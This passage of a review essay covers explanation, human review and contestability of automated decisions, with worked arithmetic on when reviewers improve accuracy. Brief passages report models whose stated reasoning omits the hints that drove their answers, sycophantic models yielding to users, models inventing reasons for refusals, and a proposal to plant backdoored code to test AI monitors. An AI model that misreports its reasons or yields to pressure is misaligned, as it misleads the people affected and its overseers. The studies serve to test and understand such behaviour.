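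To measure such omissions, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours a particular answer, and look for cases where the hint changes the model's response. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The average for hints about the user's opinion was 53.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a deployer that shows people only the final answer may be hiding the most informative part. These percentages are rough, because different ways of classifying the same responses have given overall rates almost 13 points apart. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used no planted hints and also found reasoning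 that left out or misstated what drove the answer.

Stated reasons can also make a model look more discriminatory than it is. In *Whose Alignment?* (2026), Claude labelled foreign-worker status highly important in 56.8% of cases, but the models' decisions relied on protected attributes less than the benchmark decisions did. An applicant who saw that label would think she had strong evidence of discrimination, and the deployer could answer it only by analysing many decisions.

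The question about a smaller loan is counterfactual, and models are poor at predicting how their own decisions would change. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models by having them predict, for example, whether someone earned more than $50,000, and then name a change to the person's details that would reverse the prediction. The proposed changes nearly always worked, but they were often far larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest such change, only 36% of the answers about income reversed the prediction. More capable models did no better, although all seven are now old. Instead of relying on the model's guess, a bank can enter the smaller loan and run the model again in a new conversation, which is how the researchers checked the answers.

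The best case for self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on tasks such as deciding whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then tried to predict each model's decision about a similar case, with and without its explanation of the first. The measure was

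(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it),

which is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for instance, the result is 0.3. The real results ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had made the same decision, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some knowledge of how they decide.

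However, for 5% to 15% of the explanations, all five models predicted wrongly. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Self-explanations therefore seem useful for learning roughly how a model decides, but a single one is weak evidence of why it refused a particular applicant.

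### Does a conversation improve the decision?

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested conversational explanations with 306 people. Each participant judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right about seven of them. One group saw only the advice. Another could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, counterfactuals and a tool for trying different inputs. Two groups reached the same explanations through a scripted conversation with buttons, and for one of these groups the script also compared the factors behind the model's advice with those the participant had considered most important. The last group typed questions to an agent based on GPT-4, which could run the explanation tools and write its own descriptions of the results.

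| What participants saw | Final accuracy | Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted conversation | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted conversation with comparison | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 minutes |
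| GPT-4 agent | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 minutes |

People who saw any of the explanations were much more likely to abandon a correct answer. Those who talked to the GPT-4 agent did this most often, significantly more than those with the dashboard. The researchers recruited the GPT-4 group later, as a follow-up, which makes that comparison somewhat less secure. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Every group would have done better by always following the model, which was right 70% of the time, so participants were also rejecting good advice.

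The paper's tests don't support the claim in its abstract that conversation led to better understanding and more trust than the dashboard. Participants rated their own understanding, and the researchers checked it by comparing the factors each person considered most important with the SHAP ranking. Neither of these measures, nor questionnaire ratings of trust, differed significantly between the dashboard and the scripted conversations. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse on the comparison with SHAP than all the other groups that received explanations.

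He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Their data fit this, since people who thought they understood the system well tended to be worse at keeping their correct answers. The results are also compatible with those for TalkToModel, because a conversation can help someone find out which factor mattered most without helping her tell whether the model is right about the applicant. The GPT-4 agent had access to real calculations, so connecting a language model to the decision model prevents some invented answers but doesn't solve overreliance.

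Comparing the model's reasons with the participant's own was an attempt at Miller's evaluative AI. It did not significantly improve on the ordinary scripted conversation, but it kept the recommendation on the screen, unlike the more successful experiments by Le, Miller and colleagues. The traffic-light trial with physicians suggests that showing disagreement between models may also help. Links to sources help when the source settles the question, as with Einstein's birthplace. In a chat about a loan, the closest equivalent to a source is the entry in the applicant's file that each claim is based on, such as the date and lender of a missed payment, which she or the loan officer could verify.

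### Objecting to the answer

People can argue with a chatbot when they doubt its answer, but *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about treating this as a safeguard. The researchers had 77 people use a chatbot with planted errors to rank items for surviving on the moon and in a desert, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. They then compared logs of clicks and keystrokes with how much the errors had affected each person's work.

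People who relied on the chatbot too much pasted long passages without editing them, while more careful users read the task first and revised what they pasted. But nine people in the ranking task hesitated, asked the chatbot follow-up questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?", and still relied on it heavily. A participant recalled, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me."

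The researchers told the chatbot to stand by its errors, so the study can't show how often models do this unprompted. The tasks also had low stakes and short time limits, and the link between behaviour and overreliance is only a correlation. Still, the study suggests a problem for deployers that want to prove meaningful human involvement. A transcript of a caseworker questioning the software would look impressive in court, but these nine people also questioned the chatbot. A record that the caseworker had consulted something outside the chat, such as the original file or the applicant, would be better evidence.

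Models can also give way to users too easily, a tendency known as sycophancy. Young cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which five AI assistants consistently moved towards answers that users suggested. Those were older models, and a current one might respond differently to a loan applicant.

When a language model gives in to a loan applicant's objection, the effect depends on what the language model controls. If it only translates questions, as in TalkToModel, her objection has no effect unless it changes an input. If it explains the bank's model in its own words, it may agree that her income was high enough, but the refusal still stands. If it makes the recommendation itself, she may get the loan because she insisted.

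Suppose such a model has refused 100 people, 20 of them wrongly. All 100 object, and the model reverses half of its refusals regardless of what they write. On average, it corrects 10 mistakes, makes 40 new ones and leaves 10 people wrongly refused. The bank could report that half of all challenges succeed. Anyone who had been reluctant to object would have stayed refused, even if the refusal was wrong. To know whether a challenge has corrected an error, someone has to identify the new fact or calculation that changed the result.

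### Help for people who have been refused

A language model may be more useful to a refused applicant as an adviser on her side. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) had 20 models explain denials under seven sets of rules, including American rules for food aid, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home, and either fact makes it ineligible. A small model, Gemma-4-12B, mentions only the assets. The explanation is true, but a family that brings its assets under the limit and reapplies will be refused again because of the home.

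Arunkumar therefore asks whether changing the facts an explanation cites could reverse the decision. Changing them can reverse a denial only if the explanation cites at least one fact from every reason that would be enough for a denial by itself. In six of the seven rule systems, when several reasons applied, an explanation that gave only one correct reason almost never met this test.

The strongest models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed for 92% to 99% of the denials with several reasons. Letting four smaller models reason before answering raised their pass rates from 40–77% to 89–99%. But when a denial had four or more independent reasons, six of the nine setups that used either the strongest models or reasoning passed less than 80% of the time. The weaker models did better when asked for every rule that applied. A second model was a poor check when asked only whether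 the stated reasons were correct, because it approved nearly everything. A strong model did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

The test concerns recourse, but the same logic applies to contesting a decision. If the housing agency has overvalued the family's savings, proving this removes one reason for the denial but leaves the other, their home. An appeal has to answer every reason that would be enough by itself to deny the application. Sometimes no advice on how to qualify can help. Under the three sets of benefit rules, between 45% and 86% of the possible denials with several reasons depended on facts that applicants could not reasonably change. These figures count every combination of circumstances equally, so the share among real applicants may differ. People in that position can only accept the decision or show that it was wrong, and a chatbot that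 keeps suggesting improvements will waste their time.

Language models can also draft the appeal, though Arunkumar did not test this. A high success rate among people who used such a tool would not show that it had helped them, because Medicare Advantage insurers already reverse about 80% of the denials they reconsider, and people who seek out a tool may have stronger cases or more determination than others. A fair test would offer the tool to a random half of the people with a new denial and compare the share of each half who eventually got the decision reversed. Each share would be calculated from everyone in that half, including people who never appealed, because the tool's main benefit may be that more people appeal.

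Deployers can use language models to answer those appeals. The invented reasons that Van den Bulck and colleagues found suggest that a model defending a refusal may produce a plausible reason even if the record contains none. Accurate letters can also fail. The family's model might write an appeal about the family's savings, and the agency's model might correctly reply that they exceed the limit, without either letter mentioning the home. Arunkumar recommends generating explanations from the decision rules. The agency's software would list every rule that excludes the family, and the language model would only put the list into plain words.

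## When does human review make decisions better?

A reviewer who can correct a model's mistakes can also overturn decisions it got right. If the model is usually right, most of the decisions she reviews can only get worse if she changes them.

### Reviewing every case or only appeals

Let e be the share of the model's decisions that are wrong, s the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. Review makes decisions more accurate only if

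e × s > (1 − e) × f.

In an invented example, a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of the errors but also overturns 10% of the correct decisions. She fixes 30 decisions and gets 95 wrong that the model had right, so accuracy falls from 95% to 88.5%. To avoid lowering accuracy, she could overturn no more than about 3.2% of the correct decisions. If the model were wrong only 1% of the time and she still corrected 60% of its errors, the limit would be about 0.6%.

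Now suppose she sees only cases that are appealed, and that 40% of people with a wrong decision appeal but only 2% of those with a right one. She gets 39 cases, and 20 of them were decided wrongly.

| Invented figures | Review of every case | Review on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 1,000 | 39 |
| Wrong decisions among them | 50 | 20 |
| Errors corrected | 30 | 12 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 95 | About 2 |
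| Accuracy afterwards | 88.5% | 96.0% |

When she reviews only appealed decisions, she corrects fewer errors, but accuracy rises because she never touches most of the correct decisions. With these figures, that holds only if people with a wrong decision are at least 3.2 times as likely to appeal as everyone else. If only 2% of each group appealed, she would correct fewer than one error on average and overturn about two correct decisions. Appeal rates are often low in practice, and patients with missed tumours rarely appeal.

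One kind of error may also do more harm than the other. Suppose the model reads scans, the 50 errors are all missed cancers, and the 95 spoiled decisions are unnecessary recalls. Reviewing every scan is then worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about 3.2 times as bad as recalling a healthy patient, which few people would dispute.

Review also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through a case in which fully checking a draft takes 27 minutes and an undetected error wastes ten hours. Even if the check catches every error, checking every draft saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

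A deployer can also have software choose which cases people review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food aid, assumes that 80% of the cases the software flags contain real errors. A reviewer who corrected 60% of those cases would fix more than she spoiled, even if she spoiled every flagged case that was correct. But she would never see the errors that the software can't detect. With that correction rate, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target for payment errors in the simulation, and adding ordinary review raised that number to 24.

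### Sensitivity and suspicion

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at recognising them or by becoming more suspicious. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, separate these using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily she reports an error, given the evidence she perceives. A more suspicious reviewer catches more of the wrong outputs but also flags more of the right ones.

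The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(s) − Φ⁻¹(f),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For the reviewer in the example, d′ is about 1.5. If her impressions of right and wrong outputs follow two normal curves of equal width, we can calculate what happens when she becomes more cautious but no more perceptive.

| Correct decisions she overturns | Errors she corrects | Decisions fixed, out of 50 errors | Decisions spoiled, out of 950 |
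|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 30 | 95 |
| 3% | 36% | 18 | 29 |
| 1% | 21% | 11 | 10 |
| 0.4% | 13% | 7 | 4 |

The last row is about the best she can do, and it raises accuracy only from 95% to 95.3%. Telling reviewers to override less can therefore stop them from doing harm, but it doesn't make them very useful. If her d′ were 3, she could fix about 35 decisions and spoil about 6. That improvement would have to come from better evidence, more skill or more time.

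The example treats s and f as fixed, but they probably change with how common errors are. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling data missed an average of 51.1% of the targets when 10% of the cases were targets. As targets became more common, people missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms. Pooling several people's judgements reduced most kinds of error but not the misses of rare targets, presumably because the majority was often wrong about them. If reviewers respond to model errors in the same way, a reviewer who hears appeals will correct a larger share of the errors, and spoil a larger share of the correct decisions, than one who checks everything.

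Someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count unfair outputs as errors. Suppose hiring software invites 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants to interview. By one standard the gap itself is unfair, and by another it is unfair only if the women were as qualified as the men. Until the employer picks a standard, we can't say whether a recruiter who accepted the result missed an error.

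### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

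That second average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). When the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks. On pictures of birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI again 73%, and the two together 69%. To reach 90% on the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors.

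Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A thought experiment in In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* helps to show why this is hard for weaker reviewers. A hospital's AI tool diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, and its doctors 80%. If the diagnoses are yes-or-no and the tool and the doctors err independently, a doctor will disagree with the tool on 260 of 1,000 patients, and the tool will be right in 180 of those cases. She can improve on the tool only if she picks out enough of the 80 cases in which she is right.

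In decision tasks, people and AI together also did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In creative tasks, such as writing, the estimate was positive but uncertain (g = 0.19). Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, so the analysis provides little evidence about that arrangement.

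Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. It covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Performance was better when people and AI divided the work, but this is only a correlation. The agents may have misread some studies, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Another 2026 meta-analysis, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, found that the benefits of working with language models depended on the task and were quite uncertain.

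These averages give good reason not to assume that a reviewer improves a strong model. They are weaker evidence about any particular office, because results varied greatly between experiments and researchers chose the tasks. The social workers whose use of a risk score reduced children's injuries had information that the score lacked. Where the law forbids leaving the decision to a model, the relevant comparison is between people using AI and people working alone, and in that comparison AI usually helped.

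### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and set four conditions for an effective overseer:

- **Causal power:** she can change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work fails this condition.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, the risks and what her options would do.
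- **Self-control:** she can choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that nobody could stay attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three make a person morally responsible for what happens, and that an overseer is effective if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. By this account, a deployer can't make an employee responsible for errors merely by putting her name on the form.

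The conditions are matters of degree and set no threshold for how much is enough, which Sterz and colleagues accept because that depends on the setting. They are more useful for explaining why oversight fails. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which adopts a similar list, describes software that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. The advisers lacked both knowledge and power, so better explanations of the results would have solved only part of the problem.

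Some safeguards can also work against each other. If a reviewer has to write a report justifying every override, she may think harder about each one, or she may accept outputs she knows are wrong so that she doesn't have to write the report. A manager's duty to hire the best candidates may conflict with her duty to prevent unfairness.

Other measures look more promising. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people get better at spotting a system's errors if they see examples of those errors in training. They also describe a method in which the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This has improved accuracy on certain tasks, probably in part because people step in only when the system's answer is uncertain.

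### Green's criticism of oversight policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that staff could depart from the algorithm, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that most of the evidence shows people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. They follow bad advice and override good advice. Even when they don't defer to a risk score, seeing one can make them give risk more weight than other considerations. Governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, yet ask the same staff to check the predictions.

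Green's second objection is that these policies make bad systems look safe and shift the blame for them. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked the match, but the chief and the vendors had given them the system, and having a human in the process made it easier to overlook that choice.

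Green finds a similar evasion in the Loomis judgment. The Wisconsin court approved of risk scores because they might improve sentencing, yet it upheld Loomis's sentence because the score had not changed it. Scores can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences. Green argues that if the court thought COMPAS too unreliable to influence sentences, it should not have let judges use it.

The claim that people can't oversee algorithms now seems too broad. Most of the bail judges in Angelova's study overrode the algorithm badly, but the trial with social workers went well, and call workers in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores, as Green acknowledges. His more modest claim, that nobody should assume oversight works until it has been tested, has held up much better.

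Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify it in writing. Some uses would be banned because neither accuracy nor review can make them just. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could decide most cases. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people alone would decide. In mixed cases, people would decide without the algorithm unless experiments showed that it helped them. The agency would run these experiments first with laypeople and then with its own staff, and keep monitoring after launch.

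The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval, after a public meeting, to use surveillance technology. Requiring approval in advance makes senior officials answer for a system before it harms anyone. It would have suited robodebt, which had the same basic fault in thousands of cases. But the proposal is for governments, and private banks have no elected council to approve their systems. Advance approval also can't correct a false entry in one applicant's file, so people would still need a way to appeal.

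### Review for reasons other than accuracy

One reply to Green is that accuracy is not the only reason to involve a person. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, cites *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), which identifies eight roles that people may play. These include correcting errors and limiting the damage when the system produces a bad outcome. A person can also explain a decision, listen to an objection and answer for the result.

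Human review brings these benefits only if the reviewer can deliver them. In-Mind warns that patients may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the approval added nothing. They may also assume that the doctor can explain or change the result when she can't. The argument that review improves accountability has the same weakness. A reviewer without the power or knowledge to act, both of which Sterz and colleagues require, is more likely to take the blame for a bad system than to make anyone accountable for it.

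The argument from unusual cases is stronger, and it is consistent with the arithmetic. When an applicant has just signed a permanent contract that isn't in the model's data, the model is more likely to be wrong and the reviewer has evidence that the model lacked, so both e and s are higher than usual. Such cases are hard to find. The EDPS cautions that automated systems often can't recognise cases they can't handle, and may not refer them to a person even when they detect high uncertainty. The applicant knows about her new contract, which is a good reason to let her start the review.

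### Testing reviewers

The other reply is that a deployer can measure s and f. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast such testing with a checklist, which might cover whether there is a stop button and whether someone has told the staff about overreliance. A checklist is cheap, but a system can pass it while its reviewers miss most errors. Testing shows whether reviewers catch errors, but it takes expertise and money, and the deployer may have to repeat it when the software or staff change. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two, for instance by testing where the checklist gives no clear answer.

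The deployer could test reviewers by mixing outputs it knows to be wrong into their normal work and stopping those outputs before they affect anyone. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for companies that use AI agents in their own research. The companies would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. According to the paper, nobody has yet published such a test of these human reviewers.

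The deployer must also count the correct outputs that reviewers overturn. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test which scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion, since someone who rejected everything would get full marks. It recommends including true but surprising statements in the test. A lender could use the same approach by including unusual applications that the model assessed correctly.

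A small test can easily mislead. Suppose a reviewer sees 50 wrong outputs and 50 correct ones, and overturns two of the correct ones. Her f is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, the break-even point is 3.2%, and her true rate could be well below or far above that. The deployer needs to test her on many more correct outputs than wrong ones, which also keeps errors about as rare as they are in practice. If half of the cases were wrong, she would probably become more suspicious than she is at work.

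A deployer can measure how a model's output affects a reviewer by recording her decisions before and after she sees it. The reviewer does this for a sample of cases with known answers, and the deployer can then count how often she switched from a right answer to a wrong one and how often from a wrong answer to a right one.

Records from ordinary use can provide some of this information. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which experts judged that a language model had made actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations. Clinicians kept 48 of the 115 (about 42%) out of their final notes. The figures don't include how often clinicians rejected good advice, so they can't show whether the checking was worthwhile overall. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure between clinics with and without the model.

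Testing whether reviewers catch errors is hardest where nobody knows the right answer. A court can plant a false conviction in a practice file and see whether the judge notices. It can't do the same with a wrong prediction about a defendant who stayed in jail, because nobody knows what the defendant would have done if released. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. If so, catching them would be weak evidence that a reviewer catches real errors, though missing them would still be worrying.

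If reviewers fail such a test, the deployer can give them more time or better evidence, or have them review only appeals and flagged cases. Those changes make sense if the model is good enough to run mostly unchecked. If the deployer would not trust the model without reviewers, and the reviewers can't catch its errors, then the deployer should not use the model, as Green concludes.

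## How can a system be built so that its decisions can be challenged?

A deployer that tests its reviewers may find that the software prevents them from reviewing decisions properly. For example, it might not keep the data behind a decision, or might not let reviewers change the result. These faults are much harder to fix after launch, so researchers have tried to work out what designers should include from the start.

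### A tool that scored psychotherapists

*Designing contestability* (Hirsch, Merced and colleagues, 2017) described an automated tool for training and assessing psychotherapists, and proposed contestability as a new design principle for systems that evaluate human behaviour.

The tool, CORE-MI, analyses recordings of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. It uses machine learning to label what the therapist says, counting open questions in her favour and unsolicited advice against her. It then calculates overall scores, including one for empathy. The therapist uses the tool and is also its decision subject, because a low score could harm her career.

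*The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020) lists three of the strategies that Hirsch and colleagues suggested. The first is for developers to introduce the tool in phases and improve its accuracy with feedback from expert users. The second is to let users break an overall score down into the judgements behind it, and the third is to let them record their disagreement.

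Suppose a therapist gets a low score and finds that the software counted one of her remarks as unsolicited advice. She plays the recording and hears the client ask for that advice. She can point to this particular mistake, and her supervisor can check it in a minute. If the software had shown her just the overall score, she could only have said that it felt unfair.

### A benefits system from procurement to appeal

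Alfrink and colleagues gathered ideas like these from the research literature into a framework with five features of a contestable system and six practices for the people who build and run it. *Contestable AI for criminal intelligence analysis* has since used the framework as a list of requirements. A hypothetical city that wants software to decide who qualifies for housing benefit can illustrate how the framework's parts fit together.

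Before buying a system, the city estimates how much harm a wrong decision could do and settles what people may contest, who may do so, who is accountable and what kind of review a challenge gets. The framework calls these ex-ante safeguards. If the contract includes them, the city can reject software that doesn't support explanations and human review. Houston's school district might have benefited from this, since correcting one teacher's data meant paying the supplier to rerun the whole analysis.

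During design, tenants, advice groups and caseworkers debate how the software should represent people's lives. They might disagree about whether an adult son who sleeps at home twice a week belongs to the household. The framework calls this approach agonistic, meaning that it brings conflicts into the open. The city can't consult every tenant, so it might choose a sample, much as courts choose juries. Holding a single meeting after the important choices have been made would be pointless.

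Quality assurance during development includes testing the model on cases that differ in relevant ways, such as households that are identical except for ethnicity. The city might also run a small trial with real applicants, provided it leaves time and money to act on what it learns.

Once the software is running, built-in safeguards limit what it can do by itself. A second system outside the benefits office could check each decision and send conflicting results to a caseworker. This would catch some errors, but if both systems rely on the same outdated address register, they may produce the same wrong result. Interactive control lets the caseworker correct an entry, add information or override the result.

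When a tenant's benefit stops, the explanation she gets should cover the model and also tell her that she can contest the decision, how to do so, and why the city thinks the rule behind it is a good one. The city also has to keep the inputs, the model version and the decision rules so that it can reproduce the decision months later. The tenant might also be able to change some inputs and see how the result changes, similar to the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues propose.

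If the tenant asks for human review, the reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and access to more information than the software used. The tenant must be able to reply to the reviewer, and an adviser can speak for her. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* found that such help matters a great deal to people with little power. Possible results include a reversal, a new decision or compensation. The framework also suggests publishing appeals so that people can find others with the same problem. Doing so might have exposed robodebt's unlawful averaging much sooner.

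The remaining parts concern the system as a whole. Tools for scrutiny give outsiders documents and performance figures. Third-party oversight lets a trusted auditor examine material the supplier wants to keep confidential. Risk mitigation mainly means teaching staff and tenants what the software can and can't do. Quality assurance after deployment means watching for unfair patterns and learning from appeals. But a model retrained on successful appeals would learn mostly from the cases of tenants with the time and confidence to appeal, so the city should also review a random sample of decisions that nobody contested.

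The framework is useful as a checklist, but it comes from a fairly small set of academic papers, and many of their proposals had not been tested in practice. It also doesn't rank its parts by priority. A city that can afford only some of them should probably start with the stored records and the reviewer's authority, since an appeal can't achieve much without them.

*Designing for Contestation* (2021) proposes modelling contestation systems on Australian administrative law, which it describes as refined over 40 years. An advantage is that people have used these procedures in real disputes. But under the same body of law, robodebt continued through four years of successful appeals. A designer who copies the Australian model should therefore add a way for one successful appeal to trigger a check of similar cases.

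### Four things a patient may want to contest

Ploug and Holm derive the requirements for contestability in medicine from what an individual patient would need to know. They argue that a right to disagree with a diagnosis is meaningless unless the patient has enough information to question it effectively. They identify four dimensions of an AI-assisted diagnosis that she should be able to contest, and 13 pieces of information she would need to do so.

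| Dimension | Interest it protects | Information the patient can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Use of data | Privacy, and avoiding harm from wrong or outdated records | Types of data used; where they came from |
| Possible bias | Freedom from discrimination | Training data; who labelled them; tests for bias |
| Diagnostic performance | Avoiding harm from a wrong diagnosis | Accuracy; how it was measured; key indicators behind the diagnosis; alternatives and their probabilities; what would lead to reconsideration |
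| Division of labour | Avoiding harm from badly organised work | What the AI did; what the professionals did; who is responsible |

A hospital doesn't have to give all this information to every patient. Ploug and Holm expect most patients to be satisfied with their doctor's explanation. But the hospital must always tell a patient that a doctor used AI advice, and must be able to supply the rest if she contests it. Disclosure alone would be a change for a woman who doesn't know that software helped to read her mammogram.

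The conditions for reconsidering a decision may be the most useful information for someone whose cancer the system missed. If the hospital tells her which new symptoms should bring her back despite a clear scan, she knows when to ask for the result to be reconsidered.

Ploug and Holm argue that their requirements don't make the AI less accurate, because they don't require a model simple enough for a person to follow every calculation. This is convincing for most of the requirements, since a hospital can document its training data and accuracy tests for any kind of model. It is less convincing for the key indicators behind a diagnosis, because for a complicated model these usually come from a feature attribution or a heat map, which may be unreliable.

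Ploug and Holm are more pessimistic in a later paper, *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025). They point out that doctors may simplify an already simplified explanation before passing it on. They also list reasonable questions that explanation methods don't answer. For example, a patient might ask which alternatives her doctor considered, or why the doctor followed the AI's advice. The second question is about the doctor, so the hospital can't answer it by analysing the model.

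Their 13 items are meant for healthcare, where everyone is supposed to act in the patient's interest. They suggest that lending and criminal justice may need stronger requirements, because deployers there also have other interests. For example, a bank could supply all 13 items and still choose, from many true counterfactual explanations, the one that helps the applicant least.

### Contesting a decision by argument

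Suppose a city's software stops a tenant's housing benefit because it has inferred that her adult son lives with her. An explanation tells her how the software made that inference. She also wants to know whether the decision was right under the city's rules, and for that she needs a justification. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, argue that people have to see a decision as justified before they will find the system acceptable.

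Algocate, a software prototype by Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, lets people challenge a decision by appealing to a norm that is independent of the model, such as a lending rule. The reply has to give evidence that the decision meets such a norm, so a bank can't justify a refusal just by repeating that the model produced a low score.

In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) propose conducting the whole challenge as a formal dialogue between a representative of the institution and the affected person. The dialogue draws on formal argumentation, a field that represents each argument as premises and a conclusion and works out which arguments survive the objections to them. The two sides take turns, and whoever runs out of sufficiently strong arguments loses.

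Their examples can be combined into a short dispute about a youth loan. The bank first asserts, without giving a reason, that it should refuse the loan, and the applicant can dispute this by asserting the opposite. The bank must then give a reason, so it points out that he is over 18. He replies that unemployed people under 25 also qualify, an exception that takes priority over the general rule. The bank then produces his identity card, which gives his age as 26. He loses unless he can show that the bank has misread the card or that another rule helps him.

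Bare assertions are the weakest arguments in this scheme, and facts taken from the system's input are generally the strongest. This ranking works well for an identity card, but it would favour the bank even if the bank's own records were wrong. Dignum and colleagues allow people to dispute such facts, but logic can't settle whether to believe the bank's record or the applicant's document, so someone still has to decide.

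An institution's policy and the law determine which kinds of argument people can use to challenge its decisions. An applicant rejected by a bank might claim that the decision is unfair, that the bank applied the wrong rule, or that it approved someone just like him. If a computer is to judge the dispute, the institution has to list the accepted kinds of argument in advance. It may be tempted to leave out fairness, which is hard to express in logic and potentially expensive. Dignum and colleagues suggest that people could contest the list too.

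The dialogue compares a decision with a policy, so it works even if nobody can see inside the model. This also means that a bank could win by giving a valid reason that didn't influence the model. That may not matter if the applicant was too old for the loan, but it matters a great deal if the model refused him because of his ethnicity and the bank found the age rule afterwards. Michael and Christodoulos Ioannou have built a prototype arbitrator, but the paper reports no test with people contesting a decision.

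### Putting numbers on the arguments

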